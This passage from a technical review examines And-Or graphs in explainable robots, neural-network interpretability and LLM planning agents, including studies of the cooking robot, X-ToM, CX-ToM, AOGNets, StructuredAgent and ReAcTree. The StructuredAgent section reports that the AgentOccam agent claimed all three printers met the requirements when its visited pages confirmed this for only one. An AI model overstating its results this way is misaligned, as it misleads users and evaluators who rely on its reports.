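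In an invented example, *c* is 1 and the robot hasn't explained anything yet. The person is walking towards the basket of lettuces.

| Possible sub-task | Probability before | Diff | e^(−diff) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get the plate | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.23 |
| take a lettuce | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.62 |
| use the knife | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.15 |

The program then looks up the probability of the sub-task that the robot's plan assigns to the person. If that probability is below a threshold, the robot shows an explanation. With a threshold of 0.3, the probability of 0.23 for "get the plate" would trigger an explanation.

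Taken literally, the formula applies the factor for past explanations again at every step, which has an odd consequence. Suppose λ is 2 and the person ignores the robot and keeps walking towards the basket, with the same differences between paths. Before any explanation, each step multiplies the odds of "plate" against "lettuce" by 0.22. After one explanation the multiplier is 0.45, after two it is 0.89, and after three it is 1.79. From then on, the robot would become increasingly confident that the person was fetching the plate, and would eventually stop explaining. Gao and colleagues chose *c* and λ by hand, though they suggest learning them from data.

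Gao and colleagues' robot also explains only when its partner does something it didn't expect. If the robot itself did something odd while its partner was following the plan, it would show no explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked people what they would want from a robot that cleans a kitchen, and found that they wanted short explanations when the robot did something surprising.

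### One episode of making salad

In Gao and colleagues' salad example, the robot is cutting the second lettuce and its plan has the person getting the plate. Instead, the person goes to the basket for another lettuce. The robot infers this goal from the person's path, finds that it doesn't match the plan, and displays a message.

The mismatch may occur because the person has a different goal, is performing the wrong action for the right goal, or doesn't know what an action requires or changes. The program doesn't distinguish between these causes, but the three levels of its message together address all of them.

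| Level | Content of the message | Misunderstanding it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal | the robot is preparing the lettuce, and the person should be getting the plate | a different goal |
| Action | the robot is slicing the lettuce, and the person should be taking the plate | the wrong action |
| Change of state | pictures of the scene before and after the action | not knowing what an action requires or does |

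If the person takes the lettuce anyway, the robot makes a new plan in which the person gets the plate afterwards. With the invented times above, the person would finish the lettuce at 12 seconds and have the plate at 16, and the team would serve the salad at 21 seconds instead of 17.

These four seconds are the reason for the robot's advice, but its message omits them. The robot tells the person what to do and what will change, but not why this is better than fetching a lettuce. Marfil and colleagues distinguish explanations of what a robot is doing from answers to questions such as "Why did you do this instead of that?", and put this robot's explanations in the first group. The planner has already compared alternatives, so it could supply some of the missing reasons. Gao and colleagues leave for future work explanations that contrast one action with another.

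### The apple-juice study

Gao and colleagues tested the robot in a game in which people made apple juice with it. The team takes apples from a box, slices them, puts three sliced apples into a juicer, and delivers the juice. A person who makes no mistakes needs 62 actions, and the game has about a billion possible states.

The researchers recruited 29 people, mostly students with some experience of video games, and taught them the controls and the steps of the recipe. Each person then completed two orders of juice with one of three robots:

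- The first never explained anything.
- The second gave an explanation whenever the person had done nothing for 9.3 seconds. The researchers chose this delay from an earlier test in which people could ask for help when they got stuck.
- The third gave an explanation whenever its plan and its estimate of the person's plan disagreed.

Two people in the group without explanations got lost and never finished, and the researchers excluded them. This left 27 people, with 7 in that group and 10 in each of the other two. Excluding them probably made the explanations look less useful than they were, but even if explanations made no difference, both failures would fall in that group about 9% of the time.

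| Measure | Overall test, F(2, 24) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first order | 2.038 | 0.152 |
| Time for the second order | 0.425 | 0.658 |
| How helpful people found the robot | 4.663 | 0.019 |
| How efficient people found the teamwork | 4.136 | 0.029 |

The researchers' first hypothesis was that people would work faster with the third robot than with either of the others. The overall test doesn't support this, because it found no significant difference among the three groups on the first order and nothing close to one on the second. The researchers still treat the hypothesis as confirmed, as does Gao (2022) in his doctoral dissertation, *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*.

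Their evidence is one pairwise comparison for the first order, between the third robot and the one that gave no explanations (p = 0.044). The hypothesis also covered the 9.3-second robot, but the third robot did not differ significantly from it (p = 0.120).

The p-value of 0.044 is also hard to reconcile with the overall test. The paper attributes it to Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing every pair of groups. With three groups, the square of the *t* statistic for any pair can be at most twice the overall *F*. Here that limits *t* to 2.02, so the p-value should be at least 0.055 without correction and about 0.13 with Tukey's. The reported figure may come from a separate test of the two groups.

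Gao and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect on the second order to practice, since all the participants had already made the juice once. This is plausible, and it would mean that the explanations are useful mainly to beginners. But with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on either order.

The results for people's opinions are stronger, although neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four overall tests, which would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125. People who received no explanations had little reason to call the robot helpful, so the comparison with the 9.3-second robot is more informative. The third robot scored higher than that one on both helpfulness and efficiency.

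A more recent study also found no clear gain in performance. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played a simpler version of Overcooked with a computer partner that announced its current sub-task in text, aloud, or not at all. The announcements had no significant effect on performance, but spoken ones weakened people's sense of a bond with their partner, perhaps because the voice led them to expect more cooperation than the partner could offer.

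### What the study can show about the graph

All three robots in the apple-juice study planned with the same kind of graph. The groups differed in whether people received explanations and in what triggered those explanations, so the study can't show whether the graph itself helped. Testing that would require a robot that gave similar messages at similar moments but worked out its partner's plan in some other way.

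A computer partner can announce its sub-task or infer a human's plan without an And-Or graph. The one in Fernandes and Sardinha's study uses one neural network to choose among twelve named sub-tasks and others to carry them out, so it can announce the sub-task it chooses. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DPMT*, used a language model to infer what a human partner in Overcooked knew, how they liked to work and what they intended to do. Average scores on three kitchen layouts were 121, 101 and 104 with this module and 44, 23 and 9 without it. The human players followed fixed strategies, which probably made their plans easier to infer than those of ordinary players. The result suggests that inferring a partner's plan can be very useful.

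### When the robot's graph is wrong

Gao and colleagues write, "We treat the robot's mind as the oracle", meaning that the robot's graph contains everything the team needs to know. They therefore count any mismatch as the person's mistake. This assumption was reasonable in the game, where the program read the state of the kitchen directly from the software, but a robot in a real kitchen would have to rely on its cameras.

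Suppose the plate is already on the counter, but a bowl hides it from the robot. The person can see the plate, so they go to fetch a lettuce. The robot finds a mismatch between the two plans and tells the person to get the plate, wording the instruction just as it does when it is right. The person has no way to reply. If they carry on, the robot makes a new plan from the same false belief. Later, when it needs the plate, it stops and waits for it, although the plate is already on the counter.

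People may well follow such advice. In *Who Should I Believe?* by Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), 176 people watched a video of a healthcare robot telling a user to take medication at 4 pm, although the user remembered 5 pm. Of the 166 who chose one of these times, 68% chose the robot's. A detailed explanation with system records did not significantly affect this choice.

More detail can make bad advice more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system. Some also saw the system's separate judgements of the photographs and the technical details. Seeing these judgements raised the share who followed correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share who overruled wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Cooking with a robot is a different task, but a message with three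 consistent levels could have a similar effect, because all three come from the same graph and would repeat its errors.

A robot could instead respond to a mismatch by telling the person what it expected and what it saw, then asking them to explain the difference, as Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*. A language model would use the answer to decide whether the robot or the person is missing a fact. The paper describes a planned experiment but reports no results.

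*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that accepts corrections from its user. If the robot refuses an action because its stored state lists the microwave as closed, the user can answer, "But the microwave is open!", and the program updates that state. The robot represents actions by their preconditions and effects, as an STC-AOG does, so the same kind of correction should work for the cooking robot.

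In tests on a simulated copy of the robot, the system identified the unmet precondition correctly 79% of the time. Many errors came from obscure names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy to 92%. Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested the system in a user study. It also has the opposite weakness to Gao and colleagues' robot. If the user is mistaken about the microwave, the correction adds a new error to the robot's model.

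## And-Or graphs combined with neural image recognisers

Outside its video game, the cooking robot would have to recognise plates and lettuces in camera images. Deep neural networks are good at this but hard to interpret. Researchers have combined And-Or graphs with image recognisers in three ways. They have used a graph to organise explanations of what a recogniser found, extracted a graph from a trained network, and used a graph to design the structure of a new network.

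### A performer and an explainer

Zhu's group at UCLA worked on explanations as part of a programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched in May 2017. DARPA's premise was that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe UCLA's design as two programs, a performer and an explainer. The performer interprets a scene or plans a robot's task, and outputs a spatial, temporal and causal parse graph based on features from deep networks. The explainer holds a dialogue with the user and finds the part of the parse graph that answers each question.

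The design includes three kinds of explanation. The examples below apply them to the salad that the cooking robot and its partner were making.

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | how the program built its conclusion from parts and context | serving a salad consists of cutting lettuce, getting a plate and filling it |
| Cause and counterfactual | what would happen after a different action | if you fetch a lettuce now, there will be no plate when the cutting is done |
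| Utility | why the program preferred one option | getting the plate first saves four seconds |

### Three parse graphs of one photograph

Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *X-ToM*, built an explainer for photographs of people doing sports. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else perceives and believes. The system uses three parse graphs:

- what the performer detected in the photograph (body parts, poses and actions)
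- what the explainer estimates that the user has understood so far
- what the user expects the performer to detect, which the system works out from the user's answers in a later test

Like the cooking robot's two plans, all three come from one shared And-Or graph, here of the human body.

The user sees a blurred copy of the photograph and has to decide, for example, whether the person is walking or running. The user chooses questions from a list, such as where the left arm is. The explainer answers by sharpening a circular patch of the image, which the researchers call a bubble. The performer can find a body part in three ways, and the choice of bubble reflects them. A simplified dialogue could go like this:

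| The user asks about | How the performer found it | The bubble reveals |
|---|---|---|
| the left arm | directly from the image | the arm |
| the upper body | from its parts | the arms and torso |
| the right leg | from the larger region around it | the lower body |

The explainer's estimate of the user's understanding starts as an empty graph. After each question, the program updates it with Bayes' rule, using how often earlier players asked that question at a similar point. Once the estimate includes the left arm, the program can move on to something new. In tests, about half of the bubbles showed a part the dialogue hadn't yet covered.

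A recurrent neural network chooses the bubbles. It learned from games with about 2,400 online workers, who reported their confidence and satisfaction. An inspector can read the explainer's assumptions about what the user knows, but not why the network chose a particular bubble.

To test whether the estimate of the user's understanding was useful, Akula and colleagues trained a second explainer without it. They also had three graduate students choose bubbles by hand.

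| Who chose the bubbles | Games | Users who solved the task | Mean number of bubbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer with the estimate | 500 | 81.3% | 10.5 |
| Explainer without the estimate | 500 | 77.1% | 28 |
| Graduate students | 100 | 78.9% | 6 |

The estimate made the dialogues much shorter but had little effect on how many users solved the task. The students needed even fewer bubbles than the better explainer.

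### Knowing when the program will fail

Akula and colleagues measured trust more strictly than the bottle-robot study, which asked people for a rating. Justified positive trust is the share of the performer's successes that a user correctly predicts, and justified negative trust is the same share for its failures. If the performer finds the left arm in six photographs out of ten, a user who expects it to succeed every time scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

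The researchers randomly assigned 120 people from the university's psychology subject pool to three groups. One group used X-ToM, another saw only the performer's answers, and the third saw the answers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an output. The X-ToM group scored higher than both other groups on each kind of justified trust (p < 0.01), although the scores appear only in a bar chart. The group with saliency maps did no better than the group that saw only answers.

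The test favoured X-ToM, however. Its questions covered the three ways the performer finds a body part, which are exactly what the bubbles were designed to reveal. A saliency map shows where the evidence is, but not whether the performer found an arm directly or inferred it from the torso.

The performer was also built on an And-Or graph, so the experiment shows that people can learn to predict a graph-based recogniser from explanations that follow its structure, but not that a graph can explain a neural network with no such structure. *Learning and Communicating Explainable Representations for Analytics and Autonomy*, a project poster by Zhu, Wu and colleagues, reports similar gains for tasks in a virtual kitchen and for opening bottles. Those explanations were also based on a graph of the machine's knowledge.

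### Explaining a real network with fault-lines

*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains the answers of VGG-16, a convolutional neural network. The network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The explanations are counterfactuals called fault-lines. A fault-line is the smallest set of visual concepts that someone would have to add or remove to change the network's answer. In one example, the network would change its answer from "goat" to "sheep" if the animal gained wool and lost its beard and horns.

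To find the concepts, a program collects the image regions that most influence the network's last convolutional layer and groups similar ones. It then searches for the fault-line by altering the activity in that layer, with a penalty for every concept it changes. Suppose "goat" leads "sheep" by 4 points, and adding wool would close the gap by 2.5, removing the horns by 1.0 and removing the beard by 0.8. If these effects add up, no two changes are enough, but all three close the gap by 4.3 and change the network's answer to "sheep".

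Akula and colleagues tested the method on 80 image categories. Each group had 12 non-experts and 5 computer vision experts. People studied 25 images with the network's answers and one type of explanation. They then saw eight new images without explanations and had to identify the network's answer for each. The table shows some of the justified trust scores. Random guessing would score 6.6%.

| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
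|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM (a saliency map) | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LIME (highlights influential regions) | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Counterfactual image regions | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines chosen at random | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines chosen for the user | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Akula and colleagues conclude that saliency maps don't increase trust. That conclusion fits the results for Grad-CAM better than those for LIME, which also highlights parts of the image and more than doubled the non-experts' score.

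Nearly all of the advantage came from the fault-lines. Choosing them for the individual user added only three or four points. This selection step is the only part that resembles X-ToM, and it no longer used parse graphs but tracked only which image categories the dialogue had already covered. The best results in this line of work for explaining a real neural network therefore depended little on And-Or graphs.

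The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The researchers removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they had found no way to automate this, so participants saw cleaner explanations than the method alone would produce. The groups were also small. The reported standard deviations of one to four points are hard to reconcile with eight test images per person, since one answer changes a simple percentage score by 12.5 points.

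Another experiment resembled the test of warranted trust that compares a good robot with a bad one. People saw the answers and explanations of ResNet-50 and the less accurate AlexNet on images that both networks had classified correctly, then judged which network was more reliable. Those who saw fault-lines chose ResNet-50 with a mean confidence of 7.7 out of 9, compared with 2.6 for those who saw Grad-CAM. The design is promising, but the result is tentative because each group had only four people.

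### Mining a graph from a trained network

Instead of explaining a network's answers, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, looked for object parts inside the network. They started with a copy of VGG-16 that could recognise an animal but had never had labels for its head or legs. People then drew boxes around the part of interest in 3 to 12 images. The result is an And-Or graph with four layers:

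```
Sheep's head (Or)
 ├─ front view (And)
 │    ├─ pattern 1 (Or)
 │    │    ├─ unit in the network
 │    │    └─ neighbouring unit, and so on
 │    └─ pattern 2 (Or), and so on
 └─ side view (And), and so on
```

People name the part and its views, called templates. A program finds the patterns, each covering a small area of one filter's map. It looks for patterns that respond strongly in the boxed images, appear often in the unlabelled ones and stay at a steady distance from the part. The network's weights don't change, so people can keep adding graphs for new parts.

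To locate a head, each pattern picks its best-scoring unit. A template's score is the sum of its patterns' scores, adjusted for how well their positions agree, and the top node picks the template with the highest total. Here is an invented example with three patterns per template:

| Pattern | Front view | Side view |
|---|---|---|
| near the eye | 0.8 − 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.1 |
| near the nose | 0.3 − 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.1 |
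| near the neck | 0.2 − 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The program would choose the side view and put the head where its patterns best agree.

Zhang and colleagues compared their graph with Fast R-CNN, then a leading object detector, on six kinds of animal from the PASCAL dataset. Both methods had the same boxes and many images with the whole animal marked.

| Correct results | Graph, 3 boxes | Fast R-CNN, 3 boxes | Graph, 12 boxes | Fast R-CNN, 12 boxes |
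|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the head | 73.0% | 32.7% | 75.1% | 54.5% |
| Centre of the torso | 87.7% | 66.9% | 88.5% | 78.4% |
| Box around the head | 29.2% | 15.5% | 34.6% | 31.3% |

Three boxes were enough to find most of the information the graph needed, which suggests that the network already contained it. The graph was much better at finding a part's centre than its extent, partly because each template uses a box of fixed size. The researchers cropped every test image to the animal, so neither method had to find the animal first.

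### Asking people about the hard cases

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering*, had the program choose which images people should label. It looks for the image whose label would most improve the graph's fit to the whole collection, then shows a person its guess. The person gives one of five answers:

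- The guess is correct.
- The template is right but the location is wrong.
- Both are wrong.
- The part needs a new template.
- The part isn't visible.

If the guess is wrong or the part needs a new template, the person draws a box, and the program refines or adds a branch of the graph.

On the PASCAL animals, the graph's mean error in locating a head was 14.8% of the animal's diagonal after 10 boxes, compared with 16.1% for Fast R-CNN after 30 boxes. The difference was larger for noses, muzzles and beaks, at 16.4% against 29.7%. But on heads from a larger set of 30 animal categories, Fast R-CNN with 30 boxes had a slightly lower error than the graph with 10 (10.5% against 11.3%).

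Choosing the images also reduced the error. On a dataset of birds, the error with 20 boxes was 4.3% when the program asked questions and 10.8% when the researchers picked images at random. The program asked 112 questions to get its 20 boxes, though many needed only a quick confirmation.

### How much of the mined graph can a person read?

Only the top two layers have names. In the 2016 graphs, each template had an average of 4,576 patterns, and each pattern had about 136 alternative units. A part with three templates therefore had nearly 14,000 unnamed patterns. In 2018, the average number of templates rose from about 3 after 5 boxes to about 16 after 30. Each template had roughly 3,800 patterns, so further teaching added many more unnamed patterns to the graph.

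The names of the templates are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues note that the difference between two templates was often so vague that an annotator could have chosen either. They generated images from the selected units to help readers interpret the patterns, but someone still has to decide what each image shows.

*Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017) separates the patterns from their names more clearly. Its main graph organises patterns from a trained network without any part labels. An additional And-Or graph then uses three labelled examples to link some of these patterns to a part named by people, such as "head".

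The mined graph shows that a sheep's head can be located from the network's activity, but the network may recognise the sheep mainly by its wool or the grass around it. The 2018 paper measures how much of the network's activity falls on the units the graph selects, but an active unit may have little effect on the classification. A more direct test of what the network uses would be to switch off the units linked to the head and see whether it still classifies the image as a sheep.

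### A graph as the wiring of a network

Li, Song and Wu (2017), in *AOGNets*, used an And-Or graph to design the network itself. Inside an image network, information passes from layer to layer in many parallel channels. An AOGNet block divides these channels into groups and treats the groups like the words of a sentence. With four groups, the top of the graph looks like this:

```
Groups 1–4 (Or)
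 ├─ groups 1–4 taken directly (terminal node)
 ├─ group 1 joined to groups 2–4 (And)
 ├─ groups 1–2 joined to groups 3–4 (And)
 └─ groups 1–3 joined to group 4 (And)
```

The same rules divide the smaller sequences until only single groups remain. The full block has 10 And-nodes, 10 Or-nodes and 10 terminal nodes. Li and colleagues remove some near-duplicates, such as the last branch above, which mirrors the second. They also add sideways links between nodes of the same type.

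In an AOGNet, an And-node joins the outputs of its two children end to end, and an Or-node adds up the outputs of all its children instead of choosing one. If three children produce 2, 5 and 1, an ordinary Or-node that picks the highest score returns 5, but an unweighted Or-node in an AOGNet returns 8. Every branch contributes to every answer, so no parse graph shows which option the network chose.

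The 2019 version of the paper reports these results on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 image categories. Accuracy is the share of images for which the network's top-ranked category was correct.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 77.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 83.9 | 79.6% |
| DPN-98 | 61.6 | 79.85% |
| AOGNet, small | 11.9 | 77.7% |
| AOGNet, medium | 40.3 | 80.2% |
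| AOGNet, large | 60.7 | 80.7% |

These were strong results for 2019, especially given the networks' size. AOGNets use the same basic operation as ResNets, so Li and colleagues credit the improvement to the graph structure. But their paper also lists 78.3% accuracy for ResNet-152 in a separate comparison, which suggests that differences in training or testing explain part of the gap.

Li and colleagues also report that AOGNet was the most interpretable network in their comparison. They used network dissection, which counts the different human-labelled concepts, such as objects or textures, that the filters in the last convolutional layer detect. An inspector can use it to learn that a certain filter responds to dogs. But it measures the filters, not the nodes of the graph, and an And-node that joins groups 1 and 2 has no meaning that a person could look up.

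Everything the network learns is in its weights, so training does not change the wiring diagram. The diagram would also be the same whether the network recognised sheep or tumours. Without assigned names, the nodes are therefore no easier to read than the layers of any other network, although the better dissection score suggests that this wiring may make the network more likely to learn filters that people can name.

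### When a network calls a sheep a goat

If a network labels a photograph of a sheep as a goat, the way the And-Or graph and the network are connected determines what an inspector can learn about the cause of the error.

| Available to the inspector | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Parse graph from an X-ToM performer | which parts the performer found, and whether it inferred them from other parts | why the detectors below the graph responded as they did |
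| Fault-line from CX-ToM | which of the available concepts would change the answer, such as more wool | whether a real photograph with more wool would have the same effect |
| Graph mined from the network | whether the network's activity contains enough information to locate the head | whether the head affected the answer |
| AOGNet wiring | which groups of channels the network combines, and in what order | what any group represents, and why the answer was "goat" |

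The fault-line comes closest to answering the inspector's question, and it doesn't require an And-Or graph. The inspector could check it by testing the network on photographs of the same sheep before and after shearing.

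## Agents of 2025 and 2026 that build the graph as they work

Since 2025, several groups have built agents whose graph grows during the task. The robots in the earlier sections worked from graphs that were complete before they started. Researchers drew those graphs by hand or learned them from demonstrations, and the bottle robot could not add an action that nobody had listed. In most of the newer agents, a language model writes the nodes, so researchers don't have to prepare a graph for each new task. However, this means the agent works from nodes that no one has checked beforehand.

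### A web agent with an And-Or tree

*STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, such as finding three printers that meet a list of requirements. It plans with an And-Or tree. And-nodes are sub-goals whose children usually run in a fixed order. Or-nodes hold alternative strategies, which the agent tries until one succeeds. Terminal nodes, called action nodes, are single browser operations such as typing a search, clicking a link or noting something down.

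Earlier web agents often left the whole plan to the language model. In StructuredAgent, ordinary code stores the tree, decides which node comes next and counts the retries. It calls the model only for particular jobs:

- expanding a node, which means deciding its type and writing its children
- repairing a failed node by adding or removing children
- pruning branches that a new page has made pointless, and rewording others
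- checking whether the task is complete
- summarising each page

When the model expands an Or-node, it also scores each alternative from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to succeed. Unlike the probabilities in the tea graph, these scores don't have to add up to 1, and the code uses them only to decide what to try first.

The model also determines how far to break a task down, which the designer chose in the tea graph. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes a similar prompt for simulated household tasks. The prompt instructs a model to split the task into ordered sub-goals and tag each one as a single action or as something to break down further.

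### From one recipe to the next

Lobo and colleagues trace a search on a recipe website for a vegan chocolate brownie with a rating of at least 4. The tree looks like this:

```
1 Find the recipe (And)
 ├─ 1.1 type the search
 ├─ 1.2 select a recipe (Or)
 │    ├─ 1.2.1 Recipe A    score 1.0
 │    └─ 1.2.2 Recipe B    score 0.95
 └─ 1.3 note the recipe
```

In their trace, the click on Recipe A works and the agent never tries Recipe B. Suppose instead that the page changes and the link to Recipe A stops responding. According to the published algorithms, this is what would happen:

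1. The code retries the click a few times, then marks node 1.2.1 as failed and prunes it.
2. It goes back to node 1.2 and finds that no child has succeeded but one is still untried.
3. It returns the browser to the address stored with node 1.2.
4. It calls the model to turn "Recipe B" into a browser command and carries out the click.
5. The click works, so the code marks node 1.2 as successful and moves on to node 1.3.

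If Recipe B failed too, the code would ask the model to repair node 1.2 by adding more recipes. After reaching the limit on repairs, the code would prune node 1.2, delete node 1.3 because there would be no recipe to note, and pass the failure up to the root, where the model could try to repair the whole plan.

The switch depends on what the code counts as a failure. Suppose Recipe A opens normally but has a rating of only 3.8. The click worked, so the code marks nodes 1.2.1 and 1.2 as successful. Lobo and colleagues had planned to have the model check every completed And-node against its objective, but this was too strict and caused needless retries, so the model checks only the root. The agent might therefore detect the low rating only at the end, and would then repair the root instead of moving to Recipe B.

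Returning to an earlier address also doesn't undo what the agent has done since. If the agent had submitted a form or bought something on the abandoned branch, the submission or purchase would still stand. Lobo and colleagues recommend that a person confirm any irreversible step.

### How much better the agent does

The main comparison is with AgentOccam, a web agent whose language model writes and prunes its own plan. Three language models judged the answers to the Amazon shopping tasks, while the WebArena benchmark has its own checking code.

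| Test | Language model in the agent | StructuredAgent | AgentOccam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Amazon tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.7% | 44.7% |
| Amazon tasks | Claude 3.7 | 46.7% | 38.9% |
| WebArena, 630 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 46% |
| WebArena-Verified Hard, 255 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.7% | 27.8% |
| WebArena, 281 tasks | Kimi-K2 | 40.1% | 39.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so these scores don't show what web agents can do now, but they are useful for comparing two ways to run the same model. StructuredAgent had no advantage on 89 shorter tasks from other websites, of which both agents solved between 78% and 80%. It also had no advantage with Kimi-K2. Lobo and colleagues attribute this to that model's weaker ability to break down tasks and rank alternatives.

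The result on the hard WebArena tasks is borderline. The reported p-value of 0.037 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

The lead on Amazon also depends on who judges the answers. When a human judge from outside the project marked the 60 hardest Amazon tasks, StructuredAgent completed 56.7% and AgentOccam 55.0%, a difference of one task. The human judge may have been too lenient with AgentOccam. One task asked for three wireless printers with two particular features. AgentOccam answered that all three of its printers had both, although the pages it had visited confirmed this for only one. StructuredAgent said that none of its printers fully met the requirements. The human judge passed AgentOccam and failed StructuredAgent, while the language-model judge failed both.

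### Repairs matter more than alternatives

To find out which parts of the planner helped, Lobo and colleagues switched off repairs, Or-nodes or both, using Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the results on the 60 hard Amazon tasks:

| | Repairs and Or-nodes | Repairs only | Or-nodes only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, judged by Gemini | 38.3% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Success, judged by Claude Opus | 14.5% | 20.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |
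| Repair attempts that worked | 37% | 43% | none made | none made |
| Nodes per tree | 80 | 84 | 20 | 20 |
| Or-nodes per tree | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Browser actions per task | 43 | 46 | 11 | 12 |

Repairs clearly helped, but Or-nodes could hardly help because the model rarely wrote any. Even the full version averaged fewer than one Or-node in a tree of 80 nodes, and the version with Or-nodes but no repairs was almost identical to the version with neither. Lobo and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms contribute, but their results support this only for repairs.

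In practice, StructuredAgent's tree is mostly a hierarchy of And-nodes that the model repairs when something fails. A repair serves much the same purpose as an Or-node, except that the model generates the alternative only after the failure. Someone who reads the tree at the start will therefore see few of the fallbacks the agent may use.

The versions with repairs also took about four times as many browser actions, so some of their advantage may come from persistence. A simpler agent that kept trying for as long might narrow the gap.

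Lobo and colleagues report that, with this extra work, their agent takes longer than AgentOccam, has less predictable completion times and calls the language model more often. They don't give the cost in money. On the hard tasks, the full version changed its tree an average of 172 times, counting expansions, repairs and prunings.

### A tree whose nodes are agents

In StructuredAgent, one program manages the whole tree. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, instead make each sub-goal a separate agent. Every agent node is a language model with its own sub-goal and its own record of what it has done. It can act, reason in writing, or hand the work to new agent nodes below it. If it hands the work on, it also chooses one of three control nodes, borrowed from behaviour trees:

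- A sequence node runs its children in order and fails as soon as one fails, like an And-node.
- A fallback node tries its children in order until one succeeds, like an Or-node.
- A parallel node runs all its children whatever happens, then takes a majority vote.

The parallel node has no equivalent in an And-Or graph. If an agent has to put three things on a table and manages only two, the parallel node succeeds by majority vote, whereas an And-node would fail.

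One test task is to make sure there is a wine and a juice on the coffee table. The top agent creates one agent for the wine and another for the juice, under a parallel node. The wine agent uses fallback nodes to search one room after another and finds the wine in a bedroom. The comparison method, ReAct, keeps all its reasoning and actions in one long record, and it never leaves the kitchen on the same task.

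Choi and colleagues tested the system on 100 household tasks in a simulator that describes in text what the agent can see. All versions in the table below could look up where they had last seen an object. The last three columns show ReAcTree with different sets of control nodes.

| Language model | ReAct | Sequence only | Sequence and fallback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31% | 46% | 61% | 61% |
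| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 33% | 36% | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 15% | 38% | 37% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 16% | 18% | 28% | 30% |

With sequence nodes alone, three of the four models scored only two or three points higher than ReAct. Most of the improvement came from adding fallback nodes, and parallel nodes contributed almost nothing. By contrast, Or-nodes made little difference to the web agent. This is probably because ReAcTree can't revise a sub-goal once an agent has written it, so any alternative has to be in the tree from the start. Household tasks also involve a lot of searching, and a list of rooms to try fits naturally under a fallback node.

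ReAcTree gives its agents examples from earlier successful runs. Without these examples or the record of object locations, the largest Qwen model still solved more tasks with the tree (31%) than without it (13%), but the 7B model solved fewer (2% against 7%). As with Kimi-K2 in the web agent, a hierarchy seems to help only if the model can write a sensible one or has good examples to follow.

The gains were smaller on ALFRED, a benchmark of shorter household tasks in single rooms. In rooms not in the training data, ReAcTree beat ReAct by 6.6 percentage points with the 8B LLaMA model and by 4.6 with the 70B one.

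On 19 tasks that both methods solved with the 70B LLaMA model, ReAcTree took 199 seconds on average and ReAct took 109. Each decision used about the same amount of text, but ReAcTree made more decisions. With the 8B model, ReAcTree solved almost as many tasks as ReAct did with the 70B model, and took 70 seconds.

Choi and colleagues also sorted 39 of ReAcTree's failures with the largest Qwen model by cause.

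| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 13 | the agent keeps searching the same room |
| Execution | 12 | the agent confuses one object with another |
| Ambiguous instruction | 10 | "give me 2 drinks" |
| Wrong or missing sub-goal | 4 | a necessary step isn't in the tree |

Only the failure in the last row is clearly a fault in the tree. An incomplete search might also be visible in the tree, as a room with no branch. But when an agent picks up the wrong object, every sub-goal above that action can be correct.

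### When the storage bay is full

Robots can also expand an And-Or graph without a language model. *A Framework for Task and Motion Planning Based on Expanding AND/OR Graphs* (Mastrogiovanni and Thomas, 2025) presents a planner for robots on space missions, where people can rarely intervene. A task planner chooses an action, such as picking up a sample, and a motion planner then looks for a collision-free path for the arm.

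The nodes in this graph are states of the world instead of steps. The root is the goal, the leaves are the facts that hold at the start, and the links are actions. If an action needs several states at once, a single link joins them all (And). If several actions can produce the same state, that state has a link for each (Or).

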